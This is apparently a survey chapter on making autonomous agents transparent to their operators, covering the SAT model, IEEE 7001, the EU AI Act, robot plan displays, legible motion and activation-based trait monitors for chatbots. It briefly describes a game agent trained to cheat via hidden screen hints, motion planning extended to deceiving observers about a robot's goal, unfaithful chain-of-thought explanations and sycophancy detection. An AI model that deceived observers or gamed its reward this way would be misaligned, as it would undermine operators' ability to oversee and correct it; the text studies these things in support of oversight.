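Human-state transparency is more doubtful. Lyons imagined a robot that notices the operator's fatigue or distress, alerts her, and recommends a higher level of autonomy for itself or even takes control if safety requires it. But this gives the operator one more of the robot's judgements to understand, this time about herself, and it may be wrong. There is a strong case for displaying the judgement, since she is in a good position to correct it, but a weaker one for letting the robot act on it.

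### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the SAT model, which most later experimenters have used. It defined transparency as how well an interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model takes its three-part structure from Endsley's account of situation awareness. It also draws on research into trust and on a framework that describes rational agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

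Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its projections, such as likely consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in these estimates.

The word "level" is a little misleading because the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, unlike the stages in Endsley's theory, each of which builds on the one before. A display can therefore leave some levels out. In an emergency, according to Chen and colleagues, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

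Their goal was calibrated reliance, in which operators rely on an agent only as much as its reliability warrants. They also did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable ought to lower the operator's trust in it.

### A drone changes its route

An invented example shows what each level adds. A mountain-rescue team is using a drone to look for a missing hiker. At 14:02 the drone is flying over a ridge at 60 km/h, straight towards its next search area 12 km away, when it turns off towards a river valley.

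| SAT level | Message on the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| 1: what | Leaving planned route. Now flying to search area B by the river valley, 17 km. |
| 2: why | Ridge route rejected: helicopter reported there at 14:00. Must stay 2 km from crewed aircraft. |
| 3: what next | Arrival at 14:19, 5 minutes late. Battery on return to base: 22%. Minimum allowed: 20%. |
| 3: uncertainty | No wind readings from the valley. Battery on return could be 16% to 28%. |

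The operator learns from the level 1 message that the turn is deliberate, so she can rule out a steering fault or a gust of wind. She can't judge from it whether the turn is a good idea. With the level 2 message, she can compare the drone's reason with what she knows. If she has just heard over the radio that the helicopter is leaving, she can see that the reason no longer holds.

At level 3 she learns how the detour will affect time and battery. Five minutes is not much, and 22% is above the minimum, so from this message alone she would probably let the drone carry on. The uncertainty message shows that the drone might return with less battery than the rules allow, so she may now want to shorten the search or send the drone back over the ridge once the helicopter has gone.

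These messages need not be text. Chen and colleagues describe an interface that draws a proposed route as a dashed line on the map, which becomes solid once the operator confirms it. They also describe a fuel display made of blocks, with a different colour for each part of a plan. A bright red line marks the refuelling point, and blocks beyond it turn red if a new plan would use that fuel. A similar display could show the drone's battery, with a shaded band from 16% to 28% across the minimum.

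Uncertainty is the hardest part to display well. People misread probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. After reviewing the research, Chen and colleagues suggested showing ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, using graphics where possible, and training users to interpret them, though they admitted that the literature was far from clear. In one air traffic control study they cite, colours and symbols for uncertainty helped, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

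They also advised military designers to present outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take more risks when they think in terms of losses. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the designer's choice of wording can influence the operator. "Likely to return with enough battery" and "may run out of reserve" can describe the same forecast, and an operator may well act differently on them.

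An agent should also report what it doesn't know. The Army's Autonomous Squad Member, a small supply-carrying robot that accompanies foot soldiers, was meant to notify its operator when it lacked information it needed, such as where it could find cover from enemy fire. Similarly, the drone's line about missing wind readings lets the operator see what she could find out, perhaps by asking someone in the valley.

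### Letting the operator answer

In the 2014 model, information flows from the agent to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) added communication from the operator to the agent. In its example, an agent explains that its plan takes account of three constraints. The operator, who has seen intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of them. Without the explanation, she might not have realised that an unimportant constraint was making the plan worse.

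The rescue operator could do the same when she reads that the helicopter is blocking the ridge but knows it has left. In a two-way system, she can delete the helicopter from the drone's list of constraints and the drone plans again, whereas in a one-way system she has to steer it back by hand. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wanted operators to be able to adjust every level this way, by changing a goal, questioning a reason or correcting a forecast. Like Lyons, they also wanted the agent to show what it understood of the human's tasks and of the tasks the two shared.

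The extended model describes how the levels affect one another over time. A new plan brings new constraints and new projections, and a failed projection forces the agent to replan. In one example, a vehicle expects to reach a road sign, gets stuck in mud, notices that its position doesn't match its projection, and adopts the new goal of getting out. For a display designer, this means messages go out of date together. A blank screen is better than one that updates the route after the operator has removed the helicopter but still shows arrival at 14:19.

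When they published the model, nobody had tested its two-way communication. The experiments they reviewed all varied what the agent told the human, and they left communication from the human to the agent for future work. They suggested that a chat box might work if the operator had extensive training or the agent could read ordinary language. Language models have since made the second condition much easier to meet. However, their model also calls for an agent that understands the human's intent, constraints and overall objective, which the ability to parse the human's sentences does not guarantee.

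They hoped two-way communication would reduce overload, because the operator could specify what she needs. It could also add to her work, because in a fully two-way team she has to keep the agent informed of her own goals and reasoning. This is one of the burdens of coordination that Klein and colleagues had warned about.

### Three objections

Experimenters have interpreted the SAT levels differently. Bhaskara compared the displays in a few early transparency experiments, only some of which used SAT. The lowest setting showed basic information or a bare plan, and the next added the agent's reasoning. The higher settings differed. In one experiment the third setting added predicted outcomes, while in Mercado and colleagues' experiment it added statements of uncertainty such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Wright and colleagues added the age of the information behind a recommendation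 to change a convoy's route, with the line "Time of Report: 1 [h]".

Researchers even describe the same display differently. Bhaskara says Mercado and colleagues' third setting added uncertainty, whereas Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say it added projections, including uncertainty. The original report allows such differences because it lists the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, and puts the "planning process" at level 1 but the "reasoning process" at level 2. In an experiment with the Autonomous Squad Member, the level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which closely resembles level 2 information.

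The drone example has the same problem. "Helicopter reported there at 14:00" is a reason for the detour, but the operator can also use the time to judge how far to trust that reason. If level 3 information helps in one experiment but not in another, the participants may have been shown different things. Readers therefore need to know the exact words and symbols on the screen, not just the level number.

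The second objection is that a changing environment limits how much an agent can convey in time. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), name three factors. Under time pressure, decisions come faster and there is less time to give and absorb explanations. If the agent can predict events that the operator can't, its actions will surprise the operator, and the mathematics behind its predictions is hard to explain on the spot. As the number of vehicles, people or other entities grows, the agent can track each one but the operator can't.

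The four drone messages total about 60 words. If the operator supervises ten drones and each changes its route every five minutes, she gets a set of messages every 30 seconds. At 240 words a minute, each set takes 15 seconds to read, so she spends half her time reading, not counting the time she needs to check anything or make decisions.

Scali and Macredie suggest that an agent should describe things more abstractly as the situation gets busier. They imagine a human driver with a software navigator directing them to a growing list of waypoints. When there are few waypoints, the navigator gives the exact position of each and the order in which it plans to visit them. When there are too many, it describes where on the map they are densest and gives the exact position of only the next one.

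This would give the operator less to read, but omit detail that may turn out to matter. It also adds a new mode to the agent, and pilots have had trouble with automation that changes modes by itself. Here the agent would change how it describes the world when the operator is busiest. Scali and Macredie recognize this danger and propose training people on both descriptions beforehand and marking each switch explicitly. In 2019 they were still planning the experiments to test the idea.

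A NATO paper on the "problem" of transparency raises a more radical objection, suggesting that a busy supervisor may be better served by explanation before or after the mission than during it. Christopher Miller, a researcher in human-automation interaction, takes a similar view in *Displaced Interactions in Human-Automation Relationships* (2018). People delegate work to save attention, and a supervisor who must follow all of an agent's reasoning as it happens might as well do much of the work herself.

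Moving the explanation earlier means settling the agent's rules in planning and training. If the rescue team has agreed beforehand that the drone keeps 2 km away from crewed aircraft and takes the valley when the ridge is closed, the operator needs only "Rerouted: helicopter" during the search. Moving it later means going over the recorded reasons in a debriefing, with time to ask questions and change the rules for next time. Some of the aviation evidence fits this view. Training and demonstrations helped make test pilots trust Auto GCAS, and an instructor could have corrected the Asiana trainee's false belief about HOLD long before the flight.

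But a briefing covers only what people foresaw, and a debriefing comes too late to stop an irreversible action. The approach works best if the agent reserves its messages during the mission for whatever the agreement doesn't cover. The helicopter was foreseen, so a brief notice is enough. If nobody planned for a return with less than the minimum battery, the agent should interrupt the operator to report that risk, the reason and the range.

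### From proposals to requirements

Standards bodies and legislators have turned some of these ideas into requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, because these groups need different information. Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explained the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The scale for users starts from no transparency at level 0 and goes up to level 5:

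- level 1: documentation that explains the general principles of operation and gives example scenarios
- level 2: interactive material with which users can rehearse those scenarios
- level 3: a brief, immediate explanation of the system's recent behaviour, when the user asks for one
- level 4: an answer, on request, to what the system would do in a hypothetical situation
- level 5: a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context

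The IEEE levels mostly rank when and how users get an explanation, while the SAT levels rank its content. At the first two IEEE levels, users get the explanation before the mission. An operator could ask a level 3 drone why it had just turned, and a level 4 drone what it would do if the ridge closed. The scale ranks continuous explanation highest, which is hard to reconcile with the objections about workload. However, the explanation must also adapt to the user's context, which leaves room for the system to give no explanation at times.

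The European Union's AI Act makes transparency a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Much of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and measures for human oversight.

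Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system while it runs. The design must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

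The article requires both observability and directability, in Christoffersen and Woods's terms. It does not specify what the screen should show, and nothing in it clearly corresponds to the projected outcomes of SAT level 3. The clause on automation bias is welcome but limited, because an overseer can't identify wrong outputs just by knowing about the bias.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes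 and leaves aircraft and road vehicles largely to their own legislation, so most of the machines on which researchers developed these ideas fall outside both articles.

For language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as programming or booking flights, the proposals are newer and less settled. More than twenty years after his paper with Christoffersen, Woods (2025) was still asking, in the December slides *When AI agents misbehave*, how to design software agents as collaborative players when disruptions arise. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta, had offered a partial answer that August. Their paper, *ADEPTS*, lists six capabilities that users should be able to expect of an agent: actuation, disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. To be transparent, the agent should show its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions in enough depth for the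 user to oversee and trust it.

One proposal divides transparency into three tiers. At the algorithmic tier, the agent can show how it is designed to process information, for instance by revealing its source code and its developers' standing instructions to the model. At the verbalized tier, it can explain its reasons in words or code that the user understands. A coding agent, for example, would say why it suggests reorganising part of a program. At the mechanistic tier, it can give reasons found by inspecting its components, such as which parts of a neural network contributed to an output. The tiers are cumulative, unlike the SAT levels.

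This ordering reflects how difficult each tier is to build and how deep inside the machine the information lies, more than how much it helps an operator. Someone supervising a coding agent can do little with its source code during a task, and even less with a breakdown of its neural network. She would use the verbalized tier most, and it depends heavily on faithfulness. D'Oro and colleagues give the example of a "faithful" chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. But an operator can't tell from reading the text whether it is faithful.

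ADEPTS also separates information that the SAT model groups together. It places reasons and plans under transparency, but progress, current status and the consequences of actions under evaluation. An agent could therefore reach the verbalized tier by giving an excellent reason for deleting a folder, without mentioning that the user has no backup.

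## How feedback is produced from a machine's internal state

To show operators what an agent is doing and why, a designer first has to get that information out of the machine. If a programmer listed the agent's goals, the display only has to show the relevant one. If the behaviour came from training, someone has to reconstruct the goals from numbers and may get them wrong.

### Robots with an explicit plan

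R5 is a small, cheap robot on tracks at the University of Bath, which roams around a pen looking for people. It runs on a reactive plan, a set of goals that each have a priority and a condition for starting. It doesn't work out its moves in advance. It keeps checking its sensors and pursues the highest-priority goal whose condition currently holds, interrupting another goal if necessary. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list its six goals, which they call drives, from the highest priority to the lowest:

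- Sleep: shut down for a fixed time to save battery, but only near an obstacle, where nobody will trip over the robot. The priority of this drive starts very low and climbs until the robot has slept.
- Protect Motors: stop and signal for help if the motors draw too much current.
- Moving So Look: scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
- Detect Human: if the heat sensor picks up what may be a person, move about and flash coloured lights so that the person moves too, which confirms the detection.
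- Emergency Avoid: back away from a nearby obstacle and turn towards the clearer side.
- Roam: explore, turning away from obstacles.

Whenever the robot's software tries out an element of this plan, it sends a line of text over Wi-Fi that names the element and reports whether it has started, succeeded, failed or hit an error, or is still in progress. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree and lights up the elements as these lines arrive. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) explain that an element flashes when the planner calls it, glows according to how often the planner has called it, and then gradually dims. The gradual dimming keeps recent calls visible, which is useful because a planner of this kind may make thousands of calls a minute. Users can also hide the lower branches, so a visitor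 might see only the six drives while a programmer looking for a bug sees everything.

Such a display is about as faithful as a display can be, because the software that selects the action also sends the report. But it can be no more accurate than the robot's sensors. The heat sensor can't distinguish a person from an animal, so "Detect Human" would also light up if a dog wandered into the pen. Theodorou and colleagues want users to be able to ask a robot about its reliability as well as its goals, progress and sensor readings, but a plan contains no record of how often it works, so someone has to measure that separately.

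Wortham and colleagues tested whether the display helps people who know nothing about the robot. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around its pen and interacting with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed the plan, with each drive lighting up in time with the robot's behaviour. Afterwards, all the participants explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which video each participant had seen, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Participants who saw the plan averaged 3.39 out of 6, compared with 1.86 for those who saw only the robot.

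The second experiment used the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. The researchers switched a large monitor on for some periods and off for others, and asked adult visitors to watch for at least three minutes. The 28 visitors without the display averaged 1.89 and the 27 with it averaged 3.52. The share who said they understood what the robot was trying to do rose from 50% to 89%. (The marks in the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers reworded a confusing question about why the robot stops and counted it only the second time.)

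These are large differences. In the video experiment, the gap is about 0.86 standard deviations, calculated from the published means and spreads. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report on the same 45 people, gives a figure of 0.53, which doesn't fit its own data.

It is less clear what the differences mean for an operator. The labels on the screen gave visitors some of the answers. A visitor who saw "Detect Human" light up whenever the coloured lights flashed hardly needed to work out why they were flashing. The display is meant to explain this, but the test doesn't show whether anyone could predict the robot's next move or notice a fault, and nobody had to control the robot.

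Even with the answers partly on the screen, the average score was under 60%. One viewer with a technical degree had seen the plan and still thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another wondered whether it was trying to identify an abstract picture. Unexpectedly, 65% of the people who saw the display in the video said the robot was thinking, against 36% of the others, although they rated it no more intelligent than the others did. The live experiment didn't clearly reproduce this effect.

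A robot can also report its plan in speech. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its choices of behaviour, for use where a screen is impractical. In their initial experiments, this improved observers' understanding about as much as a screen display did. The speech is close to the running commentary that Norman wanted from an autopilot. But speech is much slower than a screen, so a designer has to choose which of the plan's thousands of calls the robot should announce.

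Programmers need these displays too. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them. Broadcasting a robot's sensor readings and internal state also creates a security risk, because hackers could steal the data.

### Movement that shows the goal

Someone clearing a table alongside a robot is watching its arm and probably not a monitor, so the movement itself can serve as feedback. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that a robot can move as people expect without making its intentions obvious, contrary to what roboticists had often assumed.

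Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Legible motion lets her work out the goal quickly when she doesn't know it. Similarly, people's handwriting is predictable in their diaries, where they use their usual scrawl, and legible when someone else has to read it.

Suppose a robot is about to pick up the right-hand one of two cups. The cups stand 60 cm apart, and the robot's hand is 50 cm from each. The predictable movement is a straight line to the right cup. At first, this also brings the hand closer to the left cup, so an observer can't be sure which cup the robot is reaching for. She can tell sooner if the hand first swings out to the right.

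Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into a formula. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, which they represent with a cost for each path, such as its length. Paths with a higher cost are exponentially less likely. If the hand started at S and has now reached Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is

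P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V(Q,G)) / exp(−V(S,G)) × P(G)

Here C is the cost of the path so far, V(Q,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, V(S,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the hand moved. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. C cancels out because it is the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for. This leaves V(S,G) − V(Q,G), which is how much the hand's movement has reduced the lowest possible cost of reaching each goal.

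Suppose the cost is 1 for every 10 cm, both cups are equally likely at first, and the hand moves 10 cm.

| First 10 cm of movement | Remaining distance to right cup | Remaining distance to left cup | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 69% |
| Sideways to the right | 44.7 cm | 56.6 cm | 77% |

In the first row, the hand has come 10 cm closer to the right cup and 1.8 cm closer to the left one. The weights are exp(1.0) = 2.72 and exp(0.18) = 1.20, so the probability of the right cup is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.20) = 0.69. In the second row, the hand has come only 5.3 cm closer to the right cup but has moved 6.6 cm further from the left one, so the left cup seems a poor explanation of the movement. The second path is longer, at 54.7 cm instead of 50 cm. The percentages depend on the penalty per centimetre, which the designer has to choose.

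To produce legible motion, the robot's planner starts with the efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the probability that an observer will infer the true goal, giving the most weight to the early part of the movement. This calculation produces exaggerated movements, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose.

With two goals and the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used in their main example, a wider swing always improves the score. Real observers eventually decide that the robot isn't reaching for either cup and conclude that it is broken or doing something else. The planner therefore needs a cap on how inefficient the path may be. In the experiments reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggeration helped observers as long as the path stayed under the cap. Beyond it, the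 movement confused them and made them less confident about the robot's intent.

Another of their experiments compared one efficient path with one exaggerated path, using videos of a moving dot, a human arm, and a two-armed robot called HERB. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a measure that rewards early correct answers, the exaggerated path scored 6.75 and the efficient path 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5. The efficient path matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects are statistically significant but small.

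When HERB made the movements, observers expected the efficient path no more than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people what they thought HERB would do, and each gave a different path and a different reason. One person thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the formula, because its probabilities are only as good as the designer's guess about what the observer considers efficient. A straight line is a good guess for a human arm, but there may be no single right guess for an unfamiliar machine.

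Whether legible or predictable motion is more useful depends on whether the operator already knows the machine's goal. An F-16 pilot knows the goal of an Auto GCAS maneuver, so predictable motion suits him. A person sharing a table with a robot often doesn't know which object it will reach for next, so the exaggerated movements of legible motion would help her more.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested such motion in a physical task that people and a robot carried out together. The motion improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent, and people reported more trust and comfort. The thesis extends the mathematics to deception, since a planner that can make the true goal seem more probable to an observer can do the same for a false one. Unlike the lights on R5's plan, a movement designed for an audience is faithful only if the designer has the planner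 exaggerate towards the real target.

### Policies learned by trial and error

R5's drives and HERB's target are explicit entries in a program. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no such entries. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, so reading its parameters doesn't reveal why it selects a particular action. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed several ways to explain such policies, mostly for agents playing video games.

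The simplest method is to show the operator well-chosen clips of the agent's behavior. Many autonomous agents estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS method (2018) builds a summary from the moments when the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is largest. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and estimates 50 points for going left and 48 for going right. The choice hardly matters, because the gap is only 2. If a ghost is coming from the right, the estimates might be 50 and 5, and that moment goes into the summary. People who watched these summaries judged the agents' abilities better than people who watched less selective ones.

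Clips have the advantage of showing real behaviour, but they don't show the reasons for it, and their selection relies on the agent's own estimates. If the agent wrongly treats a dangerous choice as unimportant, the summary will tend to leave out the moment the operator needs to see.

A second method highlights the parts of the input that affect the decision. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) blurred one small patch of an Atari game's screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. The resulting picture, called a saliency map, marks the patches with a large effect. To test the method, they trained an agent to cheat by reading hints hidden in the corner of the screen. The maps highlighted the area around the hints and helped non-experts realise that the agent was playing well for the wrong reason.

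Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) found that researchers often used saliency maps to give plausible explanations of an agent's behavior without testing them. In the game Breakout, for instance, a map may highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and her colleagues moved the gap, the highlighting did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had already found a more basic fault in saliency maps for image classifiers. Some popular methods produced much the same map after the researchers scrambled the network's parameters, so the map could not have been showing what the network had learned.

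The blurring method measures a real effect on the output, so that criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But the map shows only where the network is sensitive. A person looking at a bright patch has to supply the reason for it, because the map doesn't show how the network represents what is there or whether it would respond to the same thing elsewhere.

The third approach gives the reason in words. Madumal and colleagues (2020) used a diagram of causes and effects in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which more workers bring in more resources, more resources allow more buildings, and so on. When a user asks why the agent built or didn't build something, the system follows the arrows from that action to the goal it serves. In an experiment with 120 people, those who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received simpler ones.

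However, people drew the diagram's arrows, so it represents a human understanding of StarCraft. The researchers fitted the strength of each connection to data from the game, but the network may still select its actions on some other basis. The explanation will be convincing either way, and it is most likely to mislead when the agent has found a strategy that the diagram's designers hadn't thought of.

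Huber and colleagues (2021) gave people both clips of trained agents' behaviour and saliency maps, which show what an agent attends to. The choice of clips clearly affected how well people understood the agents, while adding the maps had mixed results. Well-chosen clips may therefore be more useful than saliency maps to someone deciding how far to rely on an agent.

### Reading a language model's activations

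A language model is also a trained network, but because it writes text, operators can ask it for its reasons. Its answer is more output from the same network and may be wrong. Another option is to measure what happens inside the network while it processes a conversation.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. The activations change with every message, while the parameters stay fixed after training, so the activations are the natural place to look for the model's current state. Researchers have considerable evidence that traits such as flattery and empathy correspond to directions, meaning that the whole list of numbers shifts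 in a consistent way when the model expresses the trait.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used this to build a live display for a chatbot. They worked at the MIT Media Lab with the Llama model and selected six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sophistication and roboticness. For each trait, they found the direction as follows:

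1. Write five pairs of instructions to the model. One of each pair tells it to show the trait, and the other to show the opposite, for example honesty instead of sycophancy.
2. Run each of the ten instructions with 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. This produces 400 replies.
3. Have another language model read the replies, and throw out any that don't express what they should.
4. Average the activations over each remaining reply, then average separately over the replies with the trait and those with the opposite. Subtract the second average from the first to get the trait vector v.

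During a conversation, the system takes the activations a at the last token before the model begins its reply, and computes the score

s = (a · v) / ||v||²

The dot product a · v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The term ||v||² is the dot product of v with itself. The score measures how far the activations extend in the direction of the trait, using the length of v as the unit.

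Suppose there are two activations instead of 4,096, and the sycophantic replies average (5, 3) while the honest replies average (2, −1). Then v = (3, 4) and ||v||² = 9 + 16 = 25. If the activations are (4, 2) just before the reply to a user's message, the score is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 20/25 = 0.8.

By the same formula, the honest average scores 0.08 and the sycophantic average 1.08, so a score of 0.8 is about 70% of the way from honest to sycophantic. The two averages are always 1 apart, but zero isn't necessarily halfway between them, and the typical range of scores differs from trait to trait. Karny and colleagues therefore ran simulated conversations under extreme instructions to find the highest and lowest scores for each trait, and rescaled the display to fit. The rescaling needs care because the display's label changes from "honest" to "sycophantic" at zero.

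The system can compute the score before the model starts its reply, so in principle it can give users feedback before the behaviour occurs. But the researchers needed to check that this score still measured the trait, because the trait vector comes from averages over finished replies and the score comes from a single token before the reply.

For this check, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write instructions that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, then compared the requested level with the score. A straight line fitted the relationship well, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits (1 would be a perfect fit). Three people also rated a sample of 60 instructions without knowing the requested level, and their ratings were within about one point of it on average.

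This is good evidence that the score tracks what the instructions asked for, but weaker evidence that it tracks how the model behaves, because the researchers compared the score with the requested level, not with ratings of the replies. They also wrote messages to push an ordinary assistant towards each trait. Messages meant to draw out empathy raised its score by 0.66 on average, but those meant to draw out sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model sycophantic or the score did not detect it.

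A circular chart on the screen shows the current strength of each trait, with desirable traits in green and potentially harmful ones in red. Below it, a panel plots one trait over the course of the conversation. After each message, the system switches the panel to the trait that has changed most and marks the message that caused the change. Without these cues, a user who is reading the chat could easily miss a shift in one of six traits, a problem the designers of the Airbus A300's amber light also faced.

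Each of the experiment's 246 participants completed two sessions. In each session, they read the chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits on scales from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant and the other was a bold character that would role-play anything. Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a static chart that the system computed from the instructions alone, and 80 saw the live version.

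The researchers measured each person's error as the distance between their ratings and the model's scores. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less error. People with either display predicted the traits more accurately than people with none (d = −0.49), and also rated them more accurately after the chat (d = −0.36). Ratings after the chat were more accurate with the live display than with the static one (d = −0.32), but not clearly more accurate when the researchers compared them with the scores at the end of the conversation instead of the average over all turns. Only people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although they had become no more accurate.

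These improvements are modest, and the study marked participants against the same scores that the display showed. For the predictions, this comes close to a reading test, since the chart was next to the rating form, and Karny and colleagues treat it mainly as a check that people understood the chart. They argue that the later ratings are different because users had to combine many turns into one judgement and could not copy a number. That is true, but the display still gave them every number that went into the average. The results show that people can absorb the information on the display, but whether they then understand the chatbot better depends on whether the scores are right.

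One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator, ignored the live display, and rated the chatbot as highly empathetic after reading its replies. The empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error. But the vector behind the score may have been wrong, since the replies read as supportive, and supportive replies are most of what people mean by an empathetic chatbot. The model's internal state may also have been colder than its words.

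In other conversations the score and the text agreed better. One participant, whose static display showed mild empathy, complained that the chatbot was "incredibly robotic and uncaring." The model's live score had turned sharply negative when the participant started asking about retirement savings. The score was also strongly negative when another participant asked about politics and pensions. The model may be less warm on such subjects, or the vector may partly measure the subject. To find out, researchers could ask a separate group to rate the replies without seeing any scores, then check whether the display brings users' judgments closer to those ratings.

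Until someone does this, an activation display risks misleading users, who may well trust it more than the chatbot's own words because it looks like an instrument reading. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that a display showing low toxicity while the model is being toxic would be misleading. They also cite earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations increased users' trust. A trait vector can be wrong even when the software works as intended, whereas R5's display can light up the wrong drive only if its software has a bug.

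The evidence is also narrow. The vectors apply only to this model, a small one from 2024, and the researchers found them by instructing the model to act out each trait. Flattery that develops over a long conversation may not correspond to the same direction as flattery the model was told to produce. The chats lasted ten minutes, but the emotional dependence that worries the researchers develops over days or weeks. The researchers also did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they recommend that anyone repeating the study do so.

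The same technique can show users what a model has inferred about them. Karny and colleagues describe an earlier system, TalkTuner, that reads a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's demographics and lets the user change them. TalkTuner is a working example of what Lyons called robot-of-human transparency. It avoids part of the problem with trait scores, because users know their own age and can tell when the estimate is wrong.

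Applying these methods to commercial agents raises two further difficulties. Computing a score requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed model depend on its provider for scores. The six traits, which include empathy and sycophancy, also describe only how a model speaks, but someone supervising a coding agent needs to know what it is about to do.

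## Experiments in which operators judge an agent's proposals

Transparency is easiest to test when an agent proposes an action and waits for the operator's response. In the usual experiment, the operator manages several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. For each mission, the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as an alternative, and the operator chooses. The experimenters make the agent's recommendation wrong on a fixed share of missions and vary how much of its reasoning the operator sees.

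### One mission on the screen

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of these experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes one in which participants choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, for fuel consumption and for how easily others could discover it, and lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen show how much each score matters for that mission. Four symbols on the map mark factors such as rain, which matter only if they lie on a vehicle's path. An agent called the Recommender uses all of this information to select its preferred option, Plan A.

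The mission below follows this format, with invented numbers.

| On the screen | Drone (Plan A) | Ground vehicle (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time (importance 80%) | 30 min | 36 min |
| Discoverability (10%) | 40 | 55 |
| Fuel consumption (10%) | 50 | 45 |
| Symbol on the vehicle's path | Thunderstorm, adds 10 min | None |
| High transparency only: travel time as the Recommender calculated it | 30 min, no storm symbol | 36 min |

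The right answer is Plan B. The storm, which the Recommender did not account for, lengthens the drone's trip to 40 minutes, and travel time matters far more than any other factor.

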